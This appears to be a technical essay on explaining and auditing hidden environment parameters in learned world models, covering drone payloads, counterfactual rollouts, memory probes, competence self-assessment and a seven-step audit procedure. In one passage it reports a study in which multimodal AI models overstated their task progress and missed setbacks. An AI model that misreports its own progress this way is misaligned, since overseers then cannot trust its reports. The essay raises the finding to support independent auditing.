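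The position and velocity rows are also not independent evidence. The next position depends on the velocity during the step, so anything that alters the climb appears in both vertical rows.

### Other reasons why memory helps

Memory can improve a prediction without storing anything about a hidden parameter. The drone's state doesn't include motor speed, so if the simulated motors take time to respond to a command, a recurrent model can use the last few commands to predict the climb better, whatever the payload. Vertical motion has a high ratio in both columns, which is suspicious. Thinner warm air could explain this, since propellers produce less thrust in it, but a motor delay would produce the same pattern.

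The two models also have different architectures, so one may learn better than the other. The ratios near 1 count against a general advantage, because memory brought no gain for the battery when payload was hidden and almost none for the rotation rates when temperature was hidden. One model could still have an advantage specific to vertical motion.

Training both models on flights with one fixed payload and one fixed temperature would settle the matter, because any ratio above 1 would then have another cause. Reale and Russell do not report this comparison. In each experiment, they also included the second parameter in the state, which kept the effects of the two parameters in separate columns. In logs where both were hidden, one column would contain the effects of both.

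The latent bisimulation metric makes it possible to avoid comparing architectures. It is a sum over state variables, so it splits exactly into one part for each variable, in that variable's own units. For the two carts, the velocity part is 0.05 metres per second. Keeping the sign of the difference also gives its direction, as long as the commands are kept separate. The heavier cart gains 0.05 metres per second less under a full forward command and 0.05 more under a full reverse command, so averaging the two differences would give zero. Reale and Russell do not report this breakdown, but their method already computes the predictions it requires.

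### Imagined rollouts

An imagined rollout turns such one-step differences into a path. The world model starts from one state and follows one fixed sequence of actions, and each prediction becomes the next input:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ, h)

The rollouts differ only in the memory h, which is taken from flights with different values of the hidden parameter. Memory trained to be time-invariant suits this because it should work at any step. Reale and Russell plotted rollouts for a range of payloads together, using the colours from their map of the feature space, and did the same for temperature. Payload changed the drone's position and velocity, while temperature mainly changed how fast the battery drained.

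What a viewer can infer depends on the actions. If a cart receives ten full commands from rest and then coasts for ten steps, it reaches and holds 2 metres per second with k/m = 2, or 1 metre per second with k/m = 1. A cart with k/m = 2 and a brake that takes 5 percent of its speed per step reaches about 1.6 metres per second, then slows to about 0.96 while coasting. Both of the slower carts might look overloaded during the first ten steps, but only the braked cart loses speed while coasting. Someone who suspects a particular cause can choose actions that would expose it, with no risk to the drone.

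Because the rollouts use identical actions, the plot also shows only what those commands would do. A real controller would respond to a heavier payload with more thrust, so the imagined drone may sink where the real one would hold its height. Predicting how the drone will fly requires the policy to choose its actions inside the rollout.

The forecast curves depend on the model, so they can be smooth and well ordered but still wrong. In one of the PokeWorld models, forecast glides changed steadily with drag but in the wrong direction. Curves for extreme settings should be read with particular caution. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mapped prediction errors on the cart-and-pole task, errors grew at high velocities, where the system changes fastest and mistakes can build up over a rollout. If a light payload lets the drone fly faster, its curve may be the least reliable one in the plot.

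Recordings can test only some of these rollouts. When the model replays a recorded flight using that flight's actual start, memory and actions, we can measure how far the forecast drifts from the rest of the recording. The plot is informative because it combines a heavy flight's memory with a light flight's start, but no recording exists for that combination. A simulator can supply the true path instead. Reale and Russell had a simulator, but they do not report comparing imagined flights with simulated ones.

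### Changing one coordinate

Whereas Reale and Russell take their memories from real runs, Röder and colleagues edit the learned vector directly to test what each coordinate does. The context encoder in their system, DALI, outputs a vector of eight numbers. For the Ball-in-Cup task, they took an observation from a test episode, computed the context vector from the preceding 50 steps, and generated a 50-step rollout. They then raised one coordinate by its standard deviation across the dataset and generated a second rollout from the same observation. They did this 2,500 times for each coordinate.

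To rank the coordinates, they trained a combination of three standard classifiers to tell changed rollouts from unchanged ones. Each coordinate's score was the AUC, the probability that the combined classifier rates a random changed rollout above a random unchanged one. A coordinate with no effect would score about 0.5. The sixth coordinate scored highest.

The team then examined that coordinate in 64-step rollouts with all actions set to zero, so the ball swung without any push from the cup. In the image version, raising the coordinate made the ball hang higher in frame 40 and overtake the original in frames 15 and 45. In the version with measurements, it made the ball's height peak lower and its speed peak earlier and higher. Röder and colleagues conclude that the coordinate encodes gravity and string length together, and that a higher value means stronger gravity and a shorter string.

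The physics of a pendulum makes such a mixture unsurprising. For small swings, the time for one full swing is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string and g is gravity. At the task's default values, 0.3 metres and 9.81 metres per second squared, T is 1.10 seconds. Raising gravity by 25 percent shortens it to 0.98 seconds, and so does shortening the string by 20 percent. For swings of any size on a taut string, the angle of the string obeys an equation that contains only the ratio g/L. An encoder that has to predict the swing can do much of its work with one number for this ratio, just as a single number for k/m is enough for the cart. The training settings did not create the link, because the team drew gravity and string length independently when it varied both.

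If the coordinate stands for g/L, then "the ball swings faster" describes it better than "gravity rose and the string became shorter". The rollouts do not clearly show that both quantities changed. Stronger gravity alone would make the ball fall faster and would also lower its peak, because a ball that passes its lowest point at speed v rises by v²/2g. The higher position in frame 40 could mean a shorter string, but a faster pendulum is also at a different point in its swing by then.

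Other measurements could separate the two. While the string is taut, the distance between cup and ball equals its length. While it is slack, the ball falls freely and its acceleration equals g. Someone could read both values from an imagined rollout, enter them into the simulator and check whether it produces the same path. Röder and colleagues compare the changed rollout with the original imagined one but do not report a comparison with the simulator.

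In the Walker task, the top coordinate was the third. Röder and colleagues kept the policy's actions this time instead of setting them to zero. Both imagined walkers fell during the first 20 steps. The one with the raised coordinate then stood up and walked, while the other collapsed. They take this as a sign of stronger motors, but gravity is the other hidden parameter in that task, and weaker gravity would also make it easier to stand up.

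### A detectable change is not always a correct one

Röder and colleagues suggest that high classifier accuracy indicates a mechanistic relationship rather than a superficial correlation. Accuracy can't establish that, because any consistent difference is enough for the classifier to succeed. If raising a coordinate added one centimetre to every predicted height, the classifier could learn to detect the change perfectly, even though no combination of gravity and string length has that effect. The ranking is useful for finding coordinates that affect the model's predictions, but it doesn't test whether the resulting motion obeys the laws of mechanics.

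A related experiment has the same limitation. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the position of the paddle almost perfectly from the internal states of both models on Breakout, and the horizontal position of the ball fairly well (R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND). Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal state along the direction each probe had found:

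h' = h + αw

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. The predictions changed more as α grew, with correlations of at least 0.96, and the paper concludes that the model uses these representations. At the largest shift reported, shifting along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting along the ball directions.

Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the imagined ball moved to the position that the shift should have produced. Large enough shifts in many directions would disturb a network's output, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. The result is good evidence that the model is sensitive to these directions, but weaker evidence that the part of the model that makes predictions uses them as the ball's position.

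### Useful changes without physical names

Liu and Chen use a stricter test. They edit the memory to produce a chosen change in velocity, then compare the resulting forecast with a simulation of that change. Their method predicts the counterfactual motion correctly without naming any coordinate.

Liu and Chen began with 1,024 pairs of memories. The two memories in each pair shared a history, but for one of them, Liu and Chen edited one velocity component of the model's latest observation. They subtracted one memory from the other and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of these differences. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the current state and the requested change in velocity to calculate how far to move along each direction.

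Four directions were enough, but nothing in the experiment supports naming each one after one of the four velocity components of two objects moving in two dimensions. The decomposition selects directions by how much of the difference they account for, and each trained model has its own set. Liu and Chen tested sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and upwards, so four is the smallest tested size that passed, and three might have worked. They give the directions no physical meaning, and write that the directions "need not correspond to velocity" or any other quantity people would recognise.

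The model's own update also spreads a change made in the four directions through the rest of the memory, so the directions are not a separate store for velocity. The team estimates that less than 3 percent of the effect was still within them one step after the change. The method still worked on requests it had not been fitted on. Using directions and a formula fitted only to changes in one velocity component, the team changed both components of an object's velocity at once, and a typical model passed all the criteria in 90 percent of test cases.

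Without controls, the failed attempts to edit position would have looked successful. The edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test in all three models at every edit size, but so did rollouts with no edit or a random edit.

This approach lets an explanation name a physical quantity in the request instead of assigning it to a coordinate. "If this object had been moving 0.2 faster, it would have missed the other one" is a meaningful statement about the model even if no single number in its memory represents speed. The same approach might work for a payload, using requests such as "100 grams more" and pairs of runs that differ only in mass. This is untested, since velocity changes during a run and the environment had no hidden parameters. It would also require pairs with known masses, which unlabelled logs don't contain. Training can sometimes produce coordinates that each match a single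 cause, as it did for Baumgartner and colleagues' sparse model of springs and damping, but correct counterfactuals don't require such coordinates.

### Who supplies the name

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the learned features their physical names, already knowing what they had varied. Reale and Russell found that the hidden payload affected vertical velocity and judged that this "makes sense" for a heavier drone. They did not test whether an engineer who didn't know the hidden parameter could identify it from the table. At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that tying hidden parameters to real-world phenomena, so that people can understand them, "remains an open problem".

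The difficulty is that several causes can fit the same behaviour. A drone's upward acceleration at full power is

a = F/m − g

where F is the thrust of its motors and m is its mass. With a thrust of 20 newtons and a mass of 1 kilogram, the drone accelerates upwards at 10.2 metres per second squared. Adding a 250-gram package reduces this to 6.2. So does a fault that costs the motors a fifth of their thrust. Imagined rollouts of vertical flight would be identical in the two cases, however accurate the model. Each more specific statement therefore needs more evidence:

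| Statement about the second flight | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Something constant differs from the first flight | A distance well above that between runs of the same setting |
| The same commands produce less climb | Rollouts that agree with recorded or simulated flights |
| The ratio of thrust to weight is lower | The above, plus a physical model of the drone |
| The drone is carrying more weight | Evidence that rules out weaker motors and thinner air |

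Other state variables may help with the last row. A heavy package can change how quickly the drone rotates, while a hidden temperature would affect the battery forecast. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from outside the log, such as a scale reading or a maintenance record.

Suppose the operator attaches a known weight to the drone for a test flight, and that flight is close to the unexplained one in the feature space. This shows that extra weight could have caused the difference, but not that it did, because a motor fault could have put the unexplained flight in the same place. The test also gives the axis a direction and a first calibration point, so the operator can at least label later flights "behaves as if it had 250 grams more on board", which is accurate even when the cause is a worn motor.

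### Whether people understand such explanations

There seems to be no published user study of explanations for hidden parameters. Reale and Russell report none, and Röder and colleagues' experiments involved no human participants. The most closely related studies test only parts of the problem.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can work out what learned coordinates mean. Participants moved one slider per coordinate to make a generated image or curve match a target. On curves made by adding a wave to a straight line, participants solved 83 percent of the tasks when each slider controlled one true factor, such as slope or frequency. They solved 34 percent with an ordinary autoencoder, whose coordinates mixed the factors.

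In a smaller study with images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues asked participants to name the sliders. For one model trained to keep the digit separate from its style, people independently named the same slider "rotate", "Rotation" and "ccw" (counterclockwise), but they named another of its sliders "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". Checking whether people agree is an easy way to test a proposed name, and it requires no true values. It can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes, though. For example, five people who watch an imagined drone sink might all wrongly blame its payload.

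How people view the coordinates also matters. When participants judged from fixed examples whether a coordinate was low, medium or high, they tended to match shapes without working out what the coordinate meant. On the curves, they answered 81 percent correctly for the autoencoder but only 65 percent for the model with the true factors. Some factors were also hard to see under certain conditions, such as a change in frequency when the wave is almost flat. A payload is similarly hard to see when the drone receives no strong commands. Letting viewers choose the actions in an imagined rollout might help for the same reason that sliders did.

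In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a simulated agent that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone also saw four snapshots from the run. Beside each snapshot, one group saw a generated picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. A world model trained to run backwards in time produced these pictures. Participants then chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and an event. Those with the generated pictures were right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for the others, and they took no longer.

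That is a large effect, but the causes were visible objects, so a picture could show the answer directly. A hidden cause, such as an extra 250 grams inside a sealed package, is harder to draw. The team had also deliberately trained its agents to fail when anything changed, and it compared the pictures with no explanation, not with another kind of explanation. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also used a visible cause. Its thirteen graduate students had to find the event that made a simulated driving agent switch policies, such as being in a certain lane above another car.

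A study of hidden parameters would need different answer options. Participants could watch imagined rollouts and choose between "heavier payload", "weaker motors", "warmer air" and "cannot be determined from these rollouts". If the rollouts showed only vertical flight, the last answer would be correct whenever a heavier payload and weaker motors could both explain them. The share of participants who chose it in those cases would measure whether the explanation had made its limits clear, which a score for naming the payload would not.

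## Auditing a system whose behaviour differs between settings

Suppose a delivery drone has flown more slowly since Tuesday, and the embedding places the later flights far from the earlier ones. The drone may now respond less to the same commands. Its policy may also give gentler commands because its memory holds evidence of a heavier load. Lighter packages might fix the weaker response but not an overly cautious policy, so an auditor needs to measure the two effects separately.

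### Replaying commands, then letting the policy respond

The cart example illustrates the method with invented numbers. Its controller aims for 0.5 metres per second and gives the command u = 0.5 − v. With a motor gain of k = 2, the ratio k/m is 2 for a 1-kilogram cart and 1 for a 2-kilogram cart. An adaptive version of the controller doubles its commands, to u = 2(0.5 − v), once it detects the extra load. The table gives the velocity after five steps from rest.

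| Cart and commands | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Light cart, ordinary controller | 0.336 |
| Loaded cart, light cart's commands replayed | 0.168 |
| Loaded cart, ordinary controller | 0.205 |
| Loaded cart, adaptive controller | 0.336 |

The replay holds the commands fixed, so the environment alone causes the drop from 0.336 to 0.168. When the ordinary controller runs live, it recovers 0.037 by pushing harder when the cart is slow. It has no information about the load and reacts only to the velocity. The adaptive controller recovers the remaining 0.131, so the velocity log alone shows no change.

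The size of each effect depends on which run supplies the commands. If the light cart replays the commands that the adaptive controller gave the loaded cart, it reaches 0.672 instead of 0.336. The environment effect is twice as large in this direction, so an auditor should report results for both directions.

Replaying a whole flight's motor commands on a real drone would probably end in a crash, because nothing would correct for small disturbances. Short replays from matching states, in a simulator or a world model, avoid this problem. For the live runs, the auditor needs the policy itself as well as its logs. To distinguish simple reaction from adaptation, the auditor must also hold the policy's memory at a value from the old setting.

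OpenAI's robotics team ran a similar comparison on a simulated robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). A policy with a recurrent memory flipped a cube 50 times per trial. After the 10th and 30th flips, the team either wiped the memory or changed the physics, leaving the other unchanged. Both changes slowed the next flip, and the policy then sped up again. Wiping the memory hardly affected the failure rate, but changing the physics raised it. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still choosing actions suited to the old physics. An out-of-date memory can therefore do more harm than an empty one, although the two tests also differed in their physics.

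### From a change in dynamics to a change in outcome

An auditor also needs to know how much a change in dynamics matters for the task. For a fixed policy, the value V(s) is the total discounted reward from state s onwards. Let f₁(s) and f₂(s) be the next states in two settings when the policy chooses the action. If the dynamics are deterministic and both settings have the same rewards r,

V₁(s) = r(s) + γV₁(f₁(s))

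V₂(s) = r(s) + γV₂(f₂(s))

Suppose that f₁(s) and f₂(s) are never more than ε apart, and that V₁ has slope at most L, so that two states a distance x apart differ in value by at most Lx. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting V₁(f₂(s)) then gives

|V₁(s) − V₂(s)| ≤ γ|V₁(f₁(s)) − V₁(f₂(s))| + γ|V₁(f₂(s)) − V₂(f₂(s))|

The first term on the right is at most γLε. The second is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest difference in value at any state, which is finite if rewards are bounded. This holds for every s, so Δ ≤ γLε + γΔ, and therefore

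Δ ≤ γLε/(1 − γ)

If the policy has a memory, the state in this argument has to include it.

As a numerical example, suppose the ordinary controller runs with velocities between 0 and 1, a reward of −|0.5 − v| and γ = 0.9. The gap to the target speed shrinks by 20 percent per step on the light cart and by 10 percent on the loaded one. The light cart's value is then −|0.5 − v|/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), which has slope L = 3.57. The next velocities of the two carts differ by 0.1 × |0.5 − v|, at most ε = 0.05. The bound on the difference in value is 0.9 × 3.57 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.61, and the true difference starting from rest is 0.85.

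The bound can be much looser than this. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor γ/(1 − γ) from 9 to 99. If a small change in position can turn a safe flight into a crash, L is so large that the bound is almost uninformative.

Reale and Russell's distance can't replace ε, because it is an average over reference pairs and ε is a worst case. Suppose 99 of 100 reference pairs come from a cart cruising at 0.5 metres per second and one comes from a cart at rest. At cruising speed the command is zero and mass makes no difference, so the average difference is only 0.0005. Using that as ε gives a supposed bound of 0.016, about a fiftieth of the true loss from rest. Using the largest difference among the pairs would be safer, but it would still miss any state that no pair covers. The distance also compares a world model's predictions, so the result can't be a guarantee unless the model's errors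 are added.

An average can work if it follows the right states. Repeating the subtraction at each step of the loaded cart's own run gives

|V₁(s₀) − V₂(s₀)| ≤ L Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹εₜ

where εₜ is the difference between the two possible next states at step t of that run. From rest, this comes to 0.85, which is exactly the true difference. An auditor who can run the deployed policy in the new setting should therefore take the reference pairs from those runs and weight early steps more heavily. Reale and Russell's random policy may rarely visit the states that matter to a trained one.

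### Whether the agent's memory holds the parameter

A world model can recover k/m from the ordinary controller's log, even though that controller has no memory. Unless the agent plans with the same world model, the embedding shows only how the environment behaved, so finding out what information the agent had requires examining the agent itself.

Akkaya and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. Accuracy was close to chance at the start of a run. In the Rubik's cube task, it rose above 80 percent for the cube's size but reached only 50 to 60 percent for its mass. A policy trained to reorient a plain block stored more information about mass, perhaps because it tossed the block around while the other policy turned its cube carefully. When the network predicted which of eight ranges the size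 fell in, its uncertainty dropped from 3 bits to about 2, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four, and then levelled off. The team concludes that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act well.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for walking robots, builds such a representation on purpose. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained a policy in simulation together with an encoder that compresses 17 environment values, including payload, friction and motor strength, into a vector of eight numbers. They then trained a second network to estimate this vector from the last half second of states and actions, so that the robot could walk without the true values. Their plots show two of the eight numbers shifting when a real robot stepped onto an oily sheet. The robot's gait recovered, but these two numbers stayed at their new level while the surface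 remained slippery.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of runs with the estimated vector, 76.2 percent with the true vector and 52.1 percent with the adaptation network switched off. A version that estimated the physical values themselves succeeded in only 56.5 percent. Kumar and colleagues explain that the vector doesn't have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. A shift in the vector is good evidence that the policy has responded to a change. If the vector stays the same, the environment may still have changed in a way that calls for no new action. This design also makes auditing easier because the auditor can hold the vector's eight numbers fixed while changing the environment.

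Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, looked for structure in the memories of policies that nobody had designed to be readable. They trained agents on mazes and video games, using three kinds of recurrent network and two training methods. Each agent attempted the same maze or level repeatedly and kept its memory between attempts. Once an agent had found a good route, its memory traced the same closed loop on each attempt. After a small disturbance the memory usually returned to the loop, though this could take much longer in two games with many moving opponents.

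The arrangement of the loops matched the arrangement of the routes. Li and colleagues compared the two using a method that finds matching directions in two datasets, and the correlation was above 0.7 in each of the first ten directions. For a random network constrained to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third direction. They tested whether a maze agent uses this information by giving it the matched part of a suitable memory and randomising the rest. The agent settled on its route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising only the matched part removed the advantage.

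Editing the memory gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes what the agent does. But the hidden quantity was the layout of a maze or level, and the loops reflected routes, not physical parameters. A drone policy that flies the same way with two payloads might have similar loops for both. Because the memory returns to its loop, a single edit may wear off within a few steps, so auditors get a clearer test by holding the edited values fixed.

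### Competence reports

Reale and Russell's method came out of a wider effort to make learning systems report what they can and can't do. The US defence research agency DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) in January 2019. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done so in such conditions more than 1,000 times, while the second is 99 percent accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

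Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* project built causal models of how weather and terrain affect a robot's performance. BAE Systems developed software that detects when a system encounters an environment it has not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*.

In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) trained decision trees to predict whether an agent would reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid while an adversary chased it. A tree trained on real runs predicted the outcome from the starting positions with 87 percent accuracy, and one trained on the world model's imagined runs did so with 86 percent. When successes and failures counted equally, the figures were only 66 and 63 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The trees used only visible features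 such as distances, so they could not explain a failure that had a hidden cause.

*Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) introduced the drone testbed that Reale and Russell later modified. Draper, the research company where Reale and Russell worked, describes the drone's mission as collecting data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. The drone predicted how its missions would go and reported its confidence in a given result.

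In a fuller study, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random actions. A planner used the model to steer a fixed-wing drone towards six targets, with one minute per mission. The team simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second.

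Their confidence score, called generalized outcome assessment, starts from the outcome z that an operator would accept, written z*. If P(z) is the share of simulated missions that end with outcome z, the score is

GOA = (U − D)/(U + D)

U = Σ (z − z* + 1)P(z), over all z ≥ z*

D = Σ (z* − z)P(z), over all z < z*

The score runs from −1 to 1. Large shortfalls lower it more than small ones, so it is not a probability. Suppose the operator wants each mission to reach three targets, and half of the missions reach exactly three. The score is 0 if the other half reach two, and −0.5 if they reach none.

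| Outcome, mean (standard deviation) | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The drone would report "very good" confidence in finishing with at least 40 percent of its battery in calm air, but "very bad" confidence in the wind. These results show that the score responds sensibly to wind, but not that it is well calibrated, because Conlon and colleagues did not compare the scores with success rates on a separate set of missions.

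*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) defines competence as a belief about performance "under given starting conditions". The state of its drone included wind, air temperature and payload, and the last two stayed constant. If nobody has measured the payload, one of the starting conditions is missing, and the competency report has to average over payloads. Suppose lightly loaded drones always reach three targets, heavily loaded ones always reach one, and half of the flights are of each kind. For a requirement of three targets, the pooled score is −0.33, which is wrong for every flight. With a recovered payload coordinate, the score would be 1 for light loads and −1 for heavy ones, even if nobody knew that the coordinate represented payload.

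A recovered parameter would also help assess whether an agent's models are good enough proxies for the real world, which the outcome score does not settle. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) includes this as one factor in its framework for machine self-confidence. A large distance between runs that the agent's model treats as identical is direct evidence that the model is not a good enough proxy.

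Timing is an obstacle, because the drone has to fly for a while before its memory reflects the payload. Simulating the 25 missions took about 47 seconds on the team's laptop, which is too long to be much use during a one-minute flight. A short test flight, or reports prepared in advance for different values of the coordinate, might solve this.

Another approach updates the report only when something unexpected happens. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, compute a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the index falls below 0.05, the agent forecasts the outcome of its task again. When obstacles moved during a simulated delivery task, this agent made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts than one that assessed itself only at the start.

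A hidden parameter may never cause such a surprise. Take carts of 1 and 2 kilograms with k = 1 and random disturbances of 0.02 metres per second. Under a full command, their next velocities differ by 2.5 standard deviations, and an observation that far from the prediction has a surprise index of about 0.01. At a tenth of that command, they differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from noise at any one step. Over 100 such steps, the combined evidence again amounts to 2.5 standard deviations. A memory that accumulates evidence about a constant could detect this change, while a test of single steps would mostly miss it.

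Self-assessment also remains unreliable in much more capable systems. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used multimodal models on simulated household tasks, having them report their progress and confidence as they worked. Some actions failed without an error message, and some completed steps came undone. The models often overestimated their progress, reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks. Their confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, so auditors could use it to decide which reports to check. Auditors should not depend on a system's own account when they can measure its behaviour directly.

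### An audit procedure

The following steps put these methods in a workable order for the drone.

1. Collect runs and record the software version, the visible conditions and the motor commands for each. No later step can make up for settings absent from the data. If no logged flight had a damaged propeller, the embedding may place the first such flight among the heavy payloads. Unusually large prediction errors are a warning sign, but a new setting can also imitate a familiar one.

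2. Train the world model and the embedding, then check whether the distances between groups of runs exceed those between runs of the same setting. This can miss a parameter that the actions never exposed, or one whose effect appears only in quantities that the log leaves out.

3. Replay the same short sequences of commands from matching states in each setting. If the responses agree, look for a change in the policy. A software update that doubled the controller's commands would take the light cart to 0.461 metres per second after five steps instead of 0.336, and from the velocities alone this would look like a stronger motor. Even with commands in the log, the encoder may confuse the software version with the load unless both versions have flown the same load.

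4. Let the policy respond, first with its memory held at a value from the old setting and then with the memory free to update. The difference between the two runs measures adaptation. If these runs take place in a world model, they can be wrong wherever the policy visits states that were rare in the training data.

5. Score every run with the same reward function, then score it again with the reward function in force at the time. Reale and Russell's distance has no reward term and can't detect a change in the goal. If an operator lowers the cart's target from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second but leaves the controller alone, a cruising cart loses 0.1 at every step, or 1.0 in discounted total. That is more than the 0.85 lost from rest by doubling the mass, yet the distance is zero.

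6. Test whether the policy's memory contains the parameter, and whether replacing that part of the memory changes its actions. A probe can find information that the policy never uses. It can also fail because the task doesn't require the information, as may have happened with the mass of the Rubik's cube.

7. Repeat the audit when predictions start to fail, when the software or the goal changes, and at regular intervals in between. The regular checks are there for slow changes such as motor wear, which may never produce a surprising step. They can still miss wear that affects the whole fleet equally, unless the auditor keeps some early flights for comparison.
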